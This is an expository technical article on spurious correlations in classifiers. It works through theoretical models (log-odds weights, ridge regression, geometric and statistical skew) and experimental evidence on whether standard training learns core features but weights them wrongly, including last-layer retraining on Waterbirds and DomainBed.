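# Theoretical models in which standard training learns the right features but weights them wrongly

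## What does it mean to learn a feature but weight it wrongly?

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, give the example of a neural network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in brown desert, so the network comes to depend on background color, an easy and fairly accurate guide, and then does badly on a cow at the beach. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite networks that recognized pneumonia in chest X-rays from metal tokens particular hospitals used, rather than from signs of the disease.

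Such a network may never have learned what a cow looks like, or it may have learned this but given the background too much weight in the last step of its computation. Several mathematical models, simple enough to prove theorems about, bear on which explanation holds and when. Their results differ, partly because their assumptions about the data differ and partly because "learned" has more than one meaning.

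### The basic terms

Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), chooses the network's parameters to minimize the average loss over the training examples. For a problem with two classes, with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$ equal to +1 or −1, ERM minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i f(x_i)\big),\qquad \ell(u)=\ln(1+e^{-u}).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output, a single number whose sign is the prediction. The margin, $y f(x)$, is positive when the prediction is right and larger when the network is more confident. The loss $\ell$ is the logistic loss, though some of the models use squared error instead. Many theorems concern the population loss, which is the expected loss over the whole distribution, as if there were unlimited data.

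A core feature is a property of the input whose relation to the label stays the same when the data distribution changes. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data, but that relation may not hold when the distribution changes. The Waterbirds benchmark, for example, combines photographs of birds with photographs of landscapes, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one.

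The agreement rate $p$ is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature points to the correct label. In Waterbirds it is 95%, because 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird against the wrong kind of background. Those 240 images are the minority group and the rest are the majority group. Experimental papers usually divide the data more finely, with one group for each combination of label and background, and report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups. Average accuracy is misleading here, since a classifier that used only the background would score 95% on data like the training set and 0% on the minority group.

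Most of the models that go beyond a linear predictor use a two-layer network,

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x),\qquad \sigma(z)=\max(0,z).$$

Each hidden neuron $j$ takes the inner product of the input with its weight vector $w_j$ and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The neurons' outputs form a vector $h(x)$, called the representation. The last layer, with weights $a_j$, turns the representation into a prediction. Deep networks can be split in the same way, except that many layers compute $h(x)$ instead of one. When $f$ fails on new data, the problem may therefore be in $h$, in $a$ or in both.

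### Three things "learned" can mean

In much of the theory, a network has learned a feature when its hidden weights $w_j$ have grown in that feature's direction. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) represents the core and spurious features as fixed vectors $v_c$ and $v_s$ and tracks the inner products $\langle w_j,v_c\rangle$ and $\langle w_j,v_s\rangle$ during training. In its model, the spurious inner product grows quickly while the core one stays near its initial value. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) similarly splits each $w_j$ into components along the core pattern, along the spurious feature and in the remaining directions, and bounds how fast each component grows.

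Experimenters more often ask whether a feature is decodable, meaning that a newly trained linear map can recover it from the representation, whether or not the network's own last layer uses it. They test this with last-layer retraining, which freezes $h$, discards $a$, and fits a new last layer, usually on data where the spurious correlation no longer holds. Kirichenko and colleagues' version, Deep Feature Reweighting, uses equal numbers of examples from every group.

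Finally, one can ask whether the output relies on the feature. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, measure this with the core correlation, the average of

$$f_c(x)\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,f(x)$$

over data with balanced groups, where $f_c(x)$ is the core feature written as +1 or −1. It equals 1 when the prediction always follows the core feature and 0 when the two are unrelated. Next to it they report a decoded core correlation, the same average after refitting the last layer. A low value before the refit and a high one after it is what "learned but weighted wrongly" means in numbers.

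### A worked example

Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the input consist of two signs, $x_c$ (core) and $x_s$ (spurious), that are independent given the label. The core sign equals the label 75% of the time in both training and test. The spurious sign equals the label 85% of the time in training and 10% at test.

This is Kamath and colleagues' two-bit version of Colored MNIST, an image task from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). The original task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is low or high, and the digit's color, red or green, correlates with the label. Kamath and colleagues use two training sets, in which color agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time. Pooling them in equal parts gives 85% agreement.

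With the logistic loss and unlimited data, the best predictor is

$$f(x)=1.10\,x_c+1.73\,x_s,$$

each weight being the logarithm of the odds that its feature is right, $\ln(0.75/0.25)$ and $\ln(0.85/0.15)$. The table lists the four possible inputs for examples whose label is +1; the case of −1 is the mirror image.

| $x_c$ | $x_s$ | Share in training | Share at test | Output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
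| +1 | +1 | 63.75% | 7.5% | +2.83 | right |
| +1 | −1 | 11.25% | 67.5% | −0.64 | wrong |
| −1 | +1 | 21.25% | 2.5% | +0.64 | right |
| −1 | −1 | 3.75% | 22.5% | −2.83 | wrong |

Whenever the two signs disagree, the prediction follows $x_s$ because it has the larger weight. Accuracy is 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group, which gives 85% in training and 10% at test. Switching to squared error does not help. Kamath and colleagues find that it produces the same four predicted signs and a test loss of 0.985, about twice the 0.5 from always predicting zero.

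A two-layer network can compute this function with four hidden neurons, whose weight vectors are $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The first pair recovers the core sign, because $x_c=\sigma(x_c)-\sigma(-x_c)$, and the second pair recovers the spurious sign in the same way. The last-layer weights are $(1.10,-1.10,1.73,-1.73)$. The network's hidden weights point along both features, and both features are perfectly decodable, yet the core correlation is exactly zero.

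Suppose we freeze the hidden layer and fit a new last layer on data where $x_s$ agrees with the label half the time. The odds for $x_s$ become even, so its weight becomes $\ln 1=0$ and the predictor is $1.10\,x_c$. Its accuracy is 75% at test and at any other agreement rate. On the original training distribution, it is ten points less accurate than the previous predictor, which is why ERM did not produce it. Retraining on data with any agreement rate between 25% and 75% gives the same predictions, because the spurious weight is then smaller than 1.10 in size and the sign of $x_c$ determines every prediction.

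Whether the repair works depends on how the hidden layer stores the two signs. Take a second network with only two hidden neurons, with weight vectors $(1.10,1.73)$ and $(-1.10,-1.73)$, and a last layer of $(1,-1)$. Its output equals that of the first network on every input, but its hidden layer represents only the sum $u=1.10x_c+1.73x_s$. This sum takes the values −2.83, −0.64, 0.64 and 2.83, for which the core sign is −, +, − and + respectively. A new last layer, even with a constant term added, can only produce a function of $u$ made of two straight segments that meet at zero. Such a function can match at most three of the four signs, so accuracy on balanced data cannot exceed 62.5%, compared with 75% for the first network.

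The predictions of these two networks are indistinguishable, both before and after the correlation changes. The second network's hidden weights have a component of 1.10 in the core direction, so growth in a feature's direction does not guarantee that the feature is decodable. Growth is not necessary either, because a wide enough hidden layer with random, untrained weights would make both signs decodable here.

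### What experiments found in 2022, and since

Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, on Waterbirds with ERM. It reached 98.1% accuracy on average and 74.9% in its worst group. They then retrained the last layer on a held-out set with groups of equal size, which raised worst-group accuracy to 92.9% and lowered average accuracy to 94.2%.

In a separate run, the researchers removed the minority images from the training data, so that $p$ was 100%. The network got 38.4% in its worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, it got 94% without retraining. The two-sign predictor behaves the same way: setting $x_s=0$ leaves $1.10\,x_c$, which is right 75% of the time. The two probably also have a similar structure, since the researchers found that the network's output on a Waterbirds image is close to the sum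 of its output for the bird alone and its output for the background alone.

ImageNet contains many birds, and a network pretrained on it has largely learned the core feature of Waterbirds before seeing that dataset. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found that an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 reached 88.2% accuracy in the worst group when only a new last layer was trained on Waterbirds. Training the whole network on Waterbirds first raised this only to 92.9%. Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence about what ERM learns from spuriously correlated data. On the other image datasets they tried, including satellite photographs and chest X-rays, training on the task itself made the core feature more decodable for every model.

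Better evidence comes from networks that start from random weights. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a smaller network this way on "Dominoes" images, which stack an easy picture (a handwritten 0 or 1) on top of a harder one. When the digit always agreed with the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still classify the lower picture with high accuracy if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing. If it showed a car or a truck, the new layer did well only when the digit agreed with the label 99% or 95% of the time, rather than 100%. In these 2022 results, decodability therefore depended on how hard the core feature was and how strong the correlation was.

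Izmailov and colleagues also compared ERM with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which uses group labels to minimize the loss of the worst group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. Refitting the last layer of each network changed these to 91.1% and 90.0%. Across all the datasets, no specialized method beat ERM by more than one or two points after refitting, which suggests that those methods mostly improve the weighting.

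Later work has qualified this. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, replaced one half of a Dominoes image with another image's half and measured how much the output changed. The core half accounted for 69.9% of the total effect in an ERM network, 81.6% after last-layer retraining, and 95.6% in a network trained without the spurious correlation. Chew and Wang attribute the gap that remains after retraining to individual features that mix core and spurious information, as in the two-neuron network above.

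Retraining the last layer had seemed to help even on held-out data as imbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that the gains come mainly from better group balance. Balancing the classes or upweighting examples the network gets wrong sometimes improves that balance unnoticed. When the group balance was the same, retraining did not improve on ERM. Retraining also changes nothing in the two-sign example, where fitting a new last layer at an agreement rate of 85% gives the weights 1.10 and 1.73 again.

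In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) describe last-layer methods as both "sometimes insufficient" and "remarkably effective". LaBonte and Muthukumar object to the premise behind these methods, that networks learn both features and merely misuse one. They consider it a demanding condition on the representation that still lacks theoretical justification.

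### Two diagnoses

A little before the Waterbirds results, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, described two possible reasons a network fails on new data. Either it has learned the wrong features, or it has learned good ones but failed to find the linear predictor on top of them that generalizes best. They worked with domains, data sources that each have their own distribution, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects. They trained networks with ERM on some domains, froze the representation, and fitted a last layer with access to samples from the test domain as well. This "cheating" layer beat the best existing methods by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points, and usually came close to a network trained end to end with the same access. Fitting the last layer this way did not work well on features that had not gone through ERM on the task, so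 here, unlike on Waterbirds, the good features came from that training.

The experiment favors the diagnosis of bad weights, but a last layer fitted on data from the test domain can exploit anything that predicts the label there. If it were fitted only on the test distribution of the two-sign example, it would use the spurious feature in reverse, giving $x_s$ a weight of −2.20 and scoring 90%, which is more than the core feature can achieve. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted on all domains together, which makes reversing the spurious feature less useful. Even so, a high score is better evidence that a good linear predictor exists than of which features it uses.

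If the weights are at fault, we need to explain why minimizing the average loss puts so much weight on a feature that will later fail, and whether we can correct the weights for a new domain without labels from it. Both questions take the representation as given. To study whether the features themselves are bad, we need models in which the hidden weights are trained too. The simplest is a two-layer network without the ReLU, where we can calculate how much of the core feature survives training. The next models include the ReLU and have two simple patterns to learn. Others then have core features that are more complex than the spurious one, and the last cover the case where the spurious feature keeps the core feature from being learned at all. We need these results to understand what retraining the last layer changes inside a network and to assess the models as a whole.

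## Why does the best predictor on the training data use a spurious feature?

When the features are fixed, training only chooses their weights, and in simple models we can calculate those weights. In some of these models, the spurious feature gets weight because it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks. In others, it adds no information but still gets weight because of how gradient descent or a penalty on large weights selects among predictors.

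### Weights as log-odds

Consider all the training examples that share one input $x$, and suppose that a fraction $q$ of them have the label +1. If the predictor outputs $f$ for this input, their average logistic loss is

$$q\,\ln(1+e^{-f})+(1-q)\,\ln(1+e^{f}).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $f$ to zero gives $e^{f}=q/(1-q)$. The best output is therefore $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, the log-odds of the label.

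In the two-sign example, both labels are equally likely and the signs are independent given the label, so Bayes' rule turns the odds into a product:

$$\frac{P(y=+1\mid x_c,x_s)}{P(y=-1\mid x_c,x_s)}=\frac{P(x_c\mid y=+1)}{P(x_c\mid y=-1)}\cdot\frac{P(x_s\mid y=+1)}{P(x_s\mid y=-1)}.$$

The core factor is $0.75/0.25=3$ when $x_c=+1$ and $1/3$ when $x_c=-1$, so its logarithm is $x_c\ln 3$. The spurious factor works the same way with $0.85/0.15$. Adding the logarithms gives the predictor from the worked example:

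$$f(x)=x_c\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25}+x_s\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15}=1.10\,x_c+1.73\,x_s.$$

This calculation does not distinguish core features from spurious ones. Using the spurious sign along with the core sign reduces the lowest possible average loss on the training distribution from 0.56 to 0.35.

With an agreement rate of $p$, the spurious weight is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. When the two signs disagree, the predictor follows the spurious one if $p$ exceeds the core feature's accuracy. If the core sign were right 90% of the time, its weight would be 2.20, so it would decide every prediction, and accuracy would be 90% however the spurious correlation changed. The spurious weight would still be 1.73, but it would affect only the predictor's confidence. One feature decides every prediction here because signs have a fixed size. When features vary in size, a smaller spurious weight can still change some predictions.

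### The core share in linear regression

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, study a regression version in which both weights change smoothly. The label is a number, equal to a core signal plus noise, and the spurious feature is a noisy copy of the label:

$$y=x_c+\varepsilon_c,\qquad x_s=y+\varepsilon_s.$$

The noises are independent of each other and of $x_c$, with mean zero and variances $\eta_{core}^2$ and $\eta_{spu}^2$. In the full model both features are vectors, and $x_c$ and $x_s$ here are their components in the directions that matter for prediction.

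For a predictor $w_cx_c+w_sx_s$, substituting the two equations into the error gives

$$y-w_cx_c-w_sx_s=(1-w_c-w_s)\,x_c+(1-w_s)\,\varepsilon_c-w_s\,\varepsilon_s.$$

The three terms are independent, so the mean squared error is

$$(1-w_c-w_s)^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_c^2]+(1-w_s)^2\,\eta_{core}^2+w_s^2\,\eta_{spu}^2.$$

Only the first term contains $w_c$. Whatever $w_s$ is, choosing $w_c=1-w_s$ makes that term zero, so the best weights must sum to one. Minimizing the remaining two terms over $w_s$ gives

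$$w_c=\frac{\eta_{spu}^2}{\eta_{core}^2+\eta_{spu}^2},\qquad w_s=\frac{\eta_{core}^2}{\eta_{core}^2+\eta_{spu}^2}.$$

The core share $w_c$ is the fraction of the total weight that the best predictor on the training data gives the core feature. It depends only on the two noise variances, not on the size of the core signal. The spurious feature is useful because it is a copy of the label, including the part $\varepsilon_c$ that the core signal cannot predict.

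In the test distribution of Ye and colleagues' model, the spurious feature no longer depends on the label, so $x_s=\varepsilon_s$ and the mean squared error becomes $(1-w_c)^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_c^2]+\eta_{core}^2+w_s^2\eta_{spu}^2$. The table gives the errors for a core signal with $\mathbb{E}[x_c^2]=10$.

| Core noise variance | Spurious noise variance | Core share | Training error | Test error | Lowest possible test error |
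|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.56 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 11.04 | 4 |

Swapping variances of 1 and 4 between the core and spurious features leaves the training error unchanged, but the core feature's share of the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Most of the resulting test error comes from lost core signal, because the predictor multiplies that signal by only 0.2. Retraining the last layer can scale the core signal back up, but it also scales up the noise from the spurious feature.

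When the core noise is zero, the core share is 1 and the spurious feature gets no weight. The log-odds formula is consistent with this, since the weight of a core sign that is never wrong grows without limit while the spurious weight stays finite. Ye and colleagues treat Waterbirds as such a case, with 0% core noise and 5% spurious noise, because the bird always determines the label. Yet the ERM network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on Waterbirds misclassified one in four images in its worst group, so noise in the core feature cannot be the whole explanation.

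### A core feature that is always right

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) looked for reasons a classifier would still use a spurious feature when the task is as easy as possible. In their tasks, the core feature fully determines the label and has the same distribution in every domain. The core and spurious features are independent given the label. The spurious feature takes only two values in training, $-B$ and $B$, and the input lists the two features separately instead of mixing them.

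Each condition removes a simpler reason for failure. For example, mixing the features in the input is enough to cause failure by itself. Let $x_c=y$ and let the input be $(x_c,\;x_c+x_s)$ with $x_s=\pm0.5$. The second coordinate always has the right sign, so a predictor can use it without making training errors. The weights with the smallest Euclidean norm that give every example a margin of at least 1 are $(0.8,\,0.4)$, which puts a weight of 0.4 on $x_s$ even when $x_s$ is unrelated to the label.

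The smallest weights matter because gradient descent approaches their direction. When a linear predictor can separate the classes perfectly, infinitely many weight vectors do so. Gradient descent on the logistic loss slowly converges in direction to the max-margin predictor, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

In the simplest task that meets all the conditions, $x_c=y$ and $x_s=\pm B$, so the data consist of four points. The margin constraints are $w_c+Bw_s\ge 1$ for the majority group and $w_c-Bw_s\ge 1$ for the minority group. Adding them gives $w_c\ge 1$, so the shortest solution is $(1,0)$, and the max-margin predictor ignores the spurious feature at any agreement rate below 100%. Real classifiers do not behave this way, which Nagarajan and colleagues explain by two differences, one in the geometry of the data and one in how long gradient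 descent takes.

#### Geometric skew

Real examples are not all equally easy. Some cows are harder to recognize than others, and a larger group is likely to contain harder cases. Suppose that the hardest majority example has a core value of only 0.25 in the direction of its label, while the hardest minority example has a core value of 1. With $B=1$, the requirements are

$$0.25\,w_c+w_s\ge 1,\qquad w_c-w_s\ge 1.$$

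A predictor that uses only the core feature needs $w_c=4$. The shortest solution is $w_c=1.6$ and $w_s=0.6$, with a length of 1.71. The spurious feature adds 0.6 to the margins of the hard majority examples, which allows a much smaller $w_c$, and subtracts only 0.6 from the margins of the minority group. At test, an example with a core value of 0.25 and a disagreeing spurious feature gets a margin of $0.4-0.6=-0.2$ and is misclassified. The same happens to every disagreeing example with a core value below 0.375, although the core feature alone would classify all of them correctly.

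Nagarajan and colleagues prove this for any task that meets their conditions. Let $\|w_{all}\|$ be the length of the shortest core-only weight vector that gives every training example a margin of 1, and $\|w_{min}\|$ the length needed for the minority group alone. The geometric skew is the gap between the two. With $B=1$, a predictor that combines the spurious feature with a multiple of $w_{min}$ achieves the required margins with a length of at most $\sqrt{1+4\|w_{min}\|^2}$. If the max-margin predictor has spurious weight $w_s$ below 1, its core part must still supply a margin of $1-w_s$ on every example, which requires a length of at least $(1-w_s)\|w_{all}\|$. The max-margin predictor is the shortest of all, so

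$$(1-w_s)\,\|w_{all}\|\le\sqrt{1+4\|w_{min}\|^2}.$$

In the example, $\|w_{min}\|=1$ and $\|w_{all}\|=4$, so $w_s$ must be at least 0.44; the actual value is 0.6. As the minority group shrinks, $\|w_{min}\|$ falls and the lower bound on $w_s$ rises. There is also an upper bound, $w_s\le\|w_{all}\|/\|w_{min}\|-1$, so the spurious weight must be close to zero when the two lengths are nearly equal.

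The theorem assumes that larger datasets require longer weight vectors. Nagarajan and colleagues tested this by passing images of handwritten digits through 50,000 random ReLU neurons and classifying the digits as low or high. The max-margin predictor grew longer as they added training images. They then added a two-valued spurious feature and reversed its correlation with the label at test time. Test accuracy fell steadily as the share of training images where the feature agreed with the label rose from 50% to 100%. They do not explain why the predictor grows, but they suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples.

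They also tested a table of health records labeled for obesity, in which use of public transport was almost unrelated to the label. On the original data, the max-margin predictor classified every test example correctly and put almost no weight on transport. They then resampled the data so that the label agreed with the transport feature in 581 training examples and disagreed in 10. Trained on this data, the predictor classified 99.5% of agreeing test examples correctly and 57.2% of disagreeing ones.

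A similar calculation applies to noisy core features when the model has many more parameters than examples. Such a model can memorize an individual example from random details that no other example shares, but doing so makes its weight vector longer. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) compares how many examples different predictors have to memorize. A predictor that uses the spurious feature has to memorize the minority group, while one that uses only the core feature has to memorize a constant fraction of all the data. In expectation, that fraction is at least $\Phi(-1/\sigma_{core})$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $\sigma_{core}$ is the standard deviation of the core noise. For $\sigma_{core}=1$ this is 16%. If the spurious feature agrees with the label on 95% of examples, using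 it leaves only 5% to memorize, and so requires a shorter weight vector.

#### Statistical skew

The four-point data have no geometric skew, and gradient descent eventually ignores the spurious feature there. But Nagarajan and colleagues found that it takes extremely long to do so. They replace the logistic loss with the exponential loss $e^{-yf(x)}$, which behaves similarly and is easier to solve, and let gradient descent take infinitely small steps. Starting from zero weights and with $B=1$, the sum and difference of the weights evolve separately:

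$$w_c+w_s=\ln(1+2pt),\qquad w_c-w_s=\ln(1+2(1-p)t).$$

Here $t$ is training time, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The table gives the weights for an agreement rate of 95%.

| $t$ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Ratio of spurious to core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

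The spurious weight rises to $\frac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, half the log-odds weight from the two-sign example, and stays there. It becomes less important only because the core weight keeps growing, and the core weight grows logarithmically. At a learning rate of 0.001, reaching the third row of the table already takes a million steps.

Gradient descent acquires the spurious weight in the first few steps, when all examples have about the same loss and so affect the weights about equally. Examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label outnumber those where it disagrees, so the spurious weight grows $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ times as fast as the core weight, or 0.9 times as fast here. As the margins grow, the loss and its gradients shrink, and the ratio between the weights changes slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, for any task that meets their conditions and has no geometric skew, the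 ratio of the spurious output to the core output falls only as $1/\ln t$. The factor in front of this rate increases with $p$ and is zero when $p=0.5$.

This failure is milder than geometric skew. The core weight is always larger than the spurious weight, so the predictor classifies all four training points correctly, and reversing the correlation alone causes no errors. Errors appear when the correlation is reversed and the spurious feature is also large enough at test, about four times its training size at $t=1{,}000$.

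To test for statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two groups of images with the same geometry. They made two copies of each of 30,000 digit images and added a spurious signal that agreed with the label to one copy and a signal that disagreed to the other. They then repeated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Repetition changes the statistics but not the geometry, because it adds no new points. A fully connected network trained on the repeated data was less robust to changes in the spurious signal than one trained on the balanced data. A ResNet gave the same result on small color photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset.

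Nagarajan and colleagues suggest weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the weights, as a remedy for statistical skew, since it speeds up convergence to the max-margin predictor. The penalty has to be weak, because a very strong one keeps the weights near zero, where they point in the direction of the first gradient step. On the four points at 95% agreement, this direction has a spurious-to-core ratio of 0.9, which is worse than in any row of the table.

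### Many features and a ridge penalty

The effect of a penalty is the main subject of Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. They study ridge regression, which chooses weights to minimize

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-w^\top x_i\big)^2+\lambda\|w\|^2,$$

when the number of weights is comparable to the number of examples $n$. The label is a linear function of the core features plus independent noise. The spurious features correlate with the core features but say nothing further about the label. This differs from Ye and colleagues' model, where the spurious feature contains the label's noise. With unlimited data and no penalty, ridge regression would give Bombari and Mondelli's spurious features no weight at all.

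One way to measure the spurious correlation a model has learned is to replace the core part of an input with that of an unrelated example, keep the spurious part, and calculate the covariance $\mathcal{C}$ between the model's output and the original label. $\mathcal{C}$ is zero if the output ignores the spurious features. For a linear model it equals $w_s^\top\Sigma_{sc}w_c^*$, where $w_s$ is the spurious part of the learned weights, $\Sigma_{sc}$ is the covariance between spurious and core features, and $w_c^*$ is the vector of true core weights.

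The learned weights depend on the random sample, but in high dimensions $\mathcal{C}$ stays close to a fixed value that depends on the covariance of the features, the penalty and the amount of data. We can calculate this value as if the data were unlimited and the penalty were a larger number $\tau$, with

$$w\approx(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\Sigma\,w^*,\qquad \lambda=\tau\Big(1-\tfrac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\big[\Sigma(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\big]\Big).$$

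Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the features, and $w^*$ has the true weights on the core features and zeros on the spurious ones. The effective penalty $\tau$ exceeds $\lambda$ because a limited sample cannot determine every weight.

Suppose that the input consists of many independent pairs, each with one core and one spurious feature. Both have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and the true weights have a total length of 1. The formula then reduces to

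$$\mathcal{C}=\frac{\tau\rho^2}{(1-\rho^2)+2\tau+\tau^2}.$$

When $\tau=0$, $\mathcal{C}$ is zero. A positive penalty is larger for one large weight than for two moderate ones, so some of the core feature's weight moves to the correlated spurious feature. The term $1-\rho^2$ is the part of one feature's variance that the other does not explain. It generalizes to the Schur complement of the covariance matrix, which Bombari and Mondelli use to describe the strength of the correlation. With $\tau=0.2$, $\mathcal{C}$ is 0.04 at a correlation of 0.5, 0.16 at 0.8 and 0.34 at 0.95.

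The predictor's use of the spurious features also depends on their variance. Bombari and Mondelli treat a spurious feature as simple when its variation lies in a few directions with large variance, such as one background color that fills many pixels. A feature with large variance needs only a small weight to affect the output, so the penalty does little to limit its use. In the example with $\rho=0.8$ and $\tau=0.2$, raising the variance of the spurious features from 1 to 4 increases $\mathcal{C}$ from 0.16 to 0.21, and lowering it to 0.25 decreases $\mathcal{C}$ to 0.08.

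Users normally choose $\lambda$ to minimize the error on new data from the training distribution. Bombari and Mondelli prove that this value of $\lambda$ lies in an interval where $\mathcal{C}$ is increasing. In the example, take $\rho=0.8$, label noise of variance 0.25, and twice as many training examples as weights. Without a penalty, the test error on the training distribution is 0.50 and $\mathcal{C}$ is zero. The error is lowest, at 0.39, when $\lambda$ is about 0.13, which corresponds to $\tau=0.2$ and $\mathcal{C}=0.16$. A small penalty reduces the effect of label noise on the weights in proportion to $\tau$, while the error from shrinking the weights grows only as $\tau^2$, so some penalty always lowers the test error. $\mathcal{C}$ also grows in proportion to $\tau$, but this adds little error as long as the correlation in the training data holds.

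The ordering depends on the noise. In the example, $\mathcal{C}$ peaks at 0.2 when $\tau=0.6$ and then declines, because a heavy penalty shrinks every weight toward zero. When the labels are noisy enough, the penalty that minimizes the error lies beyond this peak, so the claim about an increasing interval does not hold for every noise level. Even then, $\mathcal{C}$ is well above zero at that penalty.

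Removing the penalty does not help if the model has more weights than examples. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, ridge regression converges to the shortest of the many weight vectors that fit the data perfectly, and $\tau$ stays positive. With half as many examples as weights, the example above gives $\tau=0.6$ at $\lambda=0$, where $\mathcal{C}$ is largest.

### From random features to trained networks

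Bombari and Mondelli extend the analysis to a random-features model, a two-layer network in which only the last layer is trained and the hidden weights stay at their random initial values. They prove that this model behaves like linear regression with additional regularization. In high dimensions, the nonlinear part of the random layer's output acts much like independent noise. Adding such noise with variance $\nu^2$ to every input of a linear regression changes the covariance from $\Sigma$ to $\Sigma+\nu^2I$, just as a ridge penalty of $\nu^2$ would. An overparameterized random-features model can therefore learn a spurious correlation even when its explicit penalty is close to zero.

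In their experiments, a two-layer ReLU network with a trained hidden layer also kept its spurious correlation at a near-zero penalty. This agrees with the random-features prediction, but it doesn't establish that the cause is the same. The formula for $\mathcal{C}$ takes the covariance of the features as given. In a random layer that covariance is fixed independently of the labels, but training the layer changes it and can enlarge the variance of whichever feature reduces the loss fastest.

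The evidence for geometric skew in deep networks has a similar gap. The length of a max-margin predictor is not well defined for a neural network, so Nagarajan and colleagues instead measured how far the weights moved from their starting values. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, this distance grew with the size of the dataset when the learning rate was constant, but leveled off when the learning rate decayed during training.

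The geometric argument helped them explain a failure that doesn't look like a standard spurious correlation. They tinted photographs of cats and dogs blue or green, independently of the label, with only about 20 green images among 18,000. When all the test images were green, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. The difference between the blue and green channels was a copy of the photograph at 90% of its original strength, with its sign reversed in the green images. A predictor that used this copy was right on nearly all the training data, and the few green images were the minority group.

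Linear predictors in Nagarajan and colleagues' tasks stop using the spurious feature once both skews are gone. But their ResNet did not become fully robust on the balanced CIFAR-10 data, which had neither skew. They suspect causes specific to how neural networks learn representations.

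## Can the weights be corrected without labels from the new domain?

With labeled data from the new domain, we could repair the predictor in the linear models above by refitting its weights. Such labels are often missing, and refitting helps a deep network only if its features are good. Rosenfeld and colleagues first used labels from the new domain to measure how good an ERM network's features are, and then proposed a way to choose the weights without those labels.

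### The frozen-feature experiment

They worked with DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) released with *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Each dataset covers several domains, and the usual test is to train on all but one and measure accuracy on the one left out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that, when carefully implemented, ERM does as well as the algorithms designed for this test.

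Rosenfeld and colleagues trained their "cheating" last layer by logistic regression on the frozen features of a pretrained ResNet-50 that they had fine-tuned with ERM. They used data from the test domain for this, but held out the images they scored the layer on. The table compares this layer with two other kinds of cheating.

| Features learned from | Last layer fitted on | Accuracy on the test domain |
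|---|---|---|
| Training domains | Training and test domains | 10 to 15 points above the best existing methods |
| Training and test domains | Training and test domains | Usually similar to the first row; about 5 points higher on a few domains |
| Pretraining only | Training and test domains | Not reliably good |

Fitting a new last layer (first row) closed most of the gap between ordinary ERM and the second row, so ERM had learned features that are useful in the new domain. Logistic regression may not find the best classifier for these features, so the first row is a lower bound on the performance they allow.

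The third row rules out the explanation that a large network has so many features that a linear classifier on top of them could fit almost any task, whether or not the features suit it. If that were the reason, the classifier would also have worked on the pretrained network, before any fine-tuning. It did not, so the researchers credit the fine-tuning. The number of features still matters somewhat. When the researchers made the last hidden layer much narrower, the advantage over ordinary ERM shrank but did not disappear.

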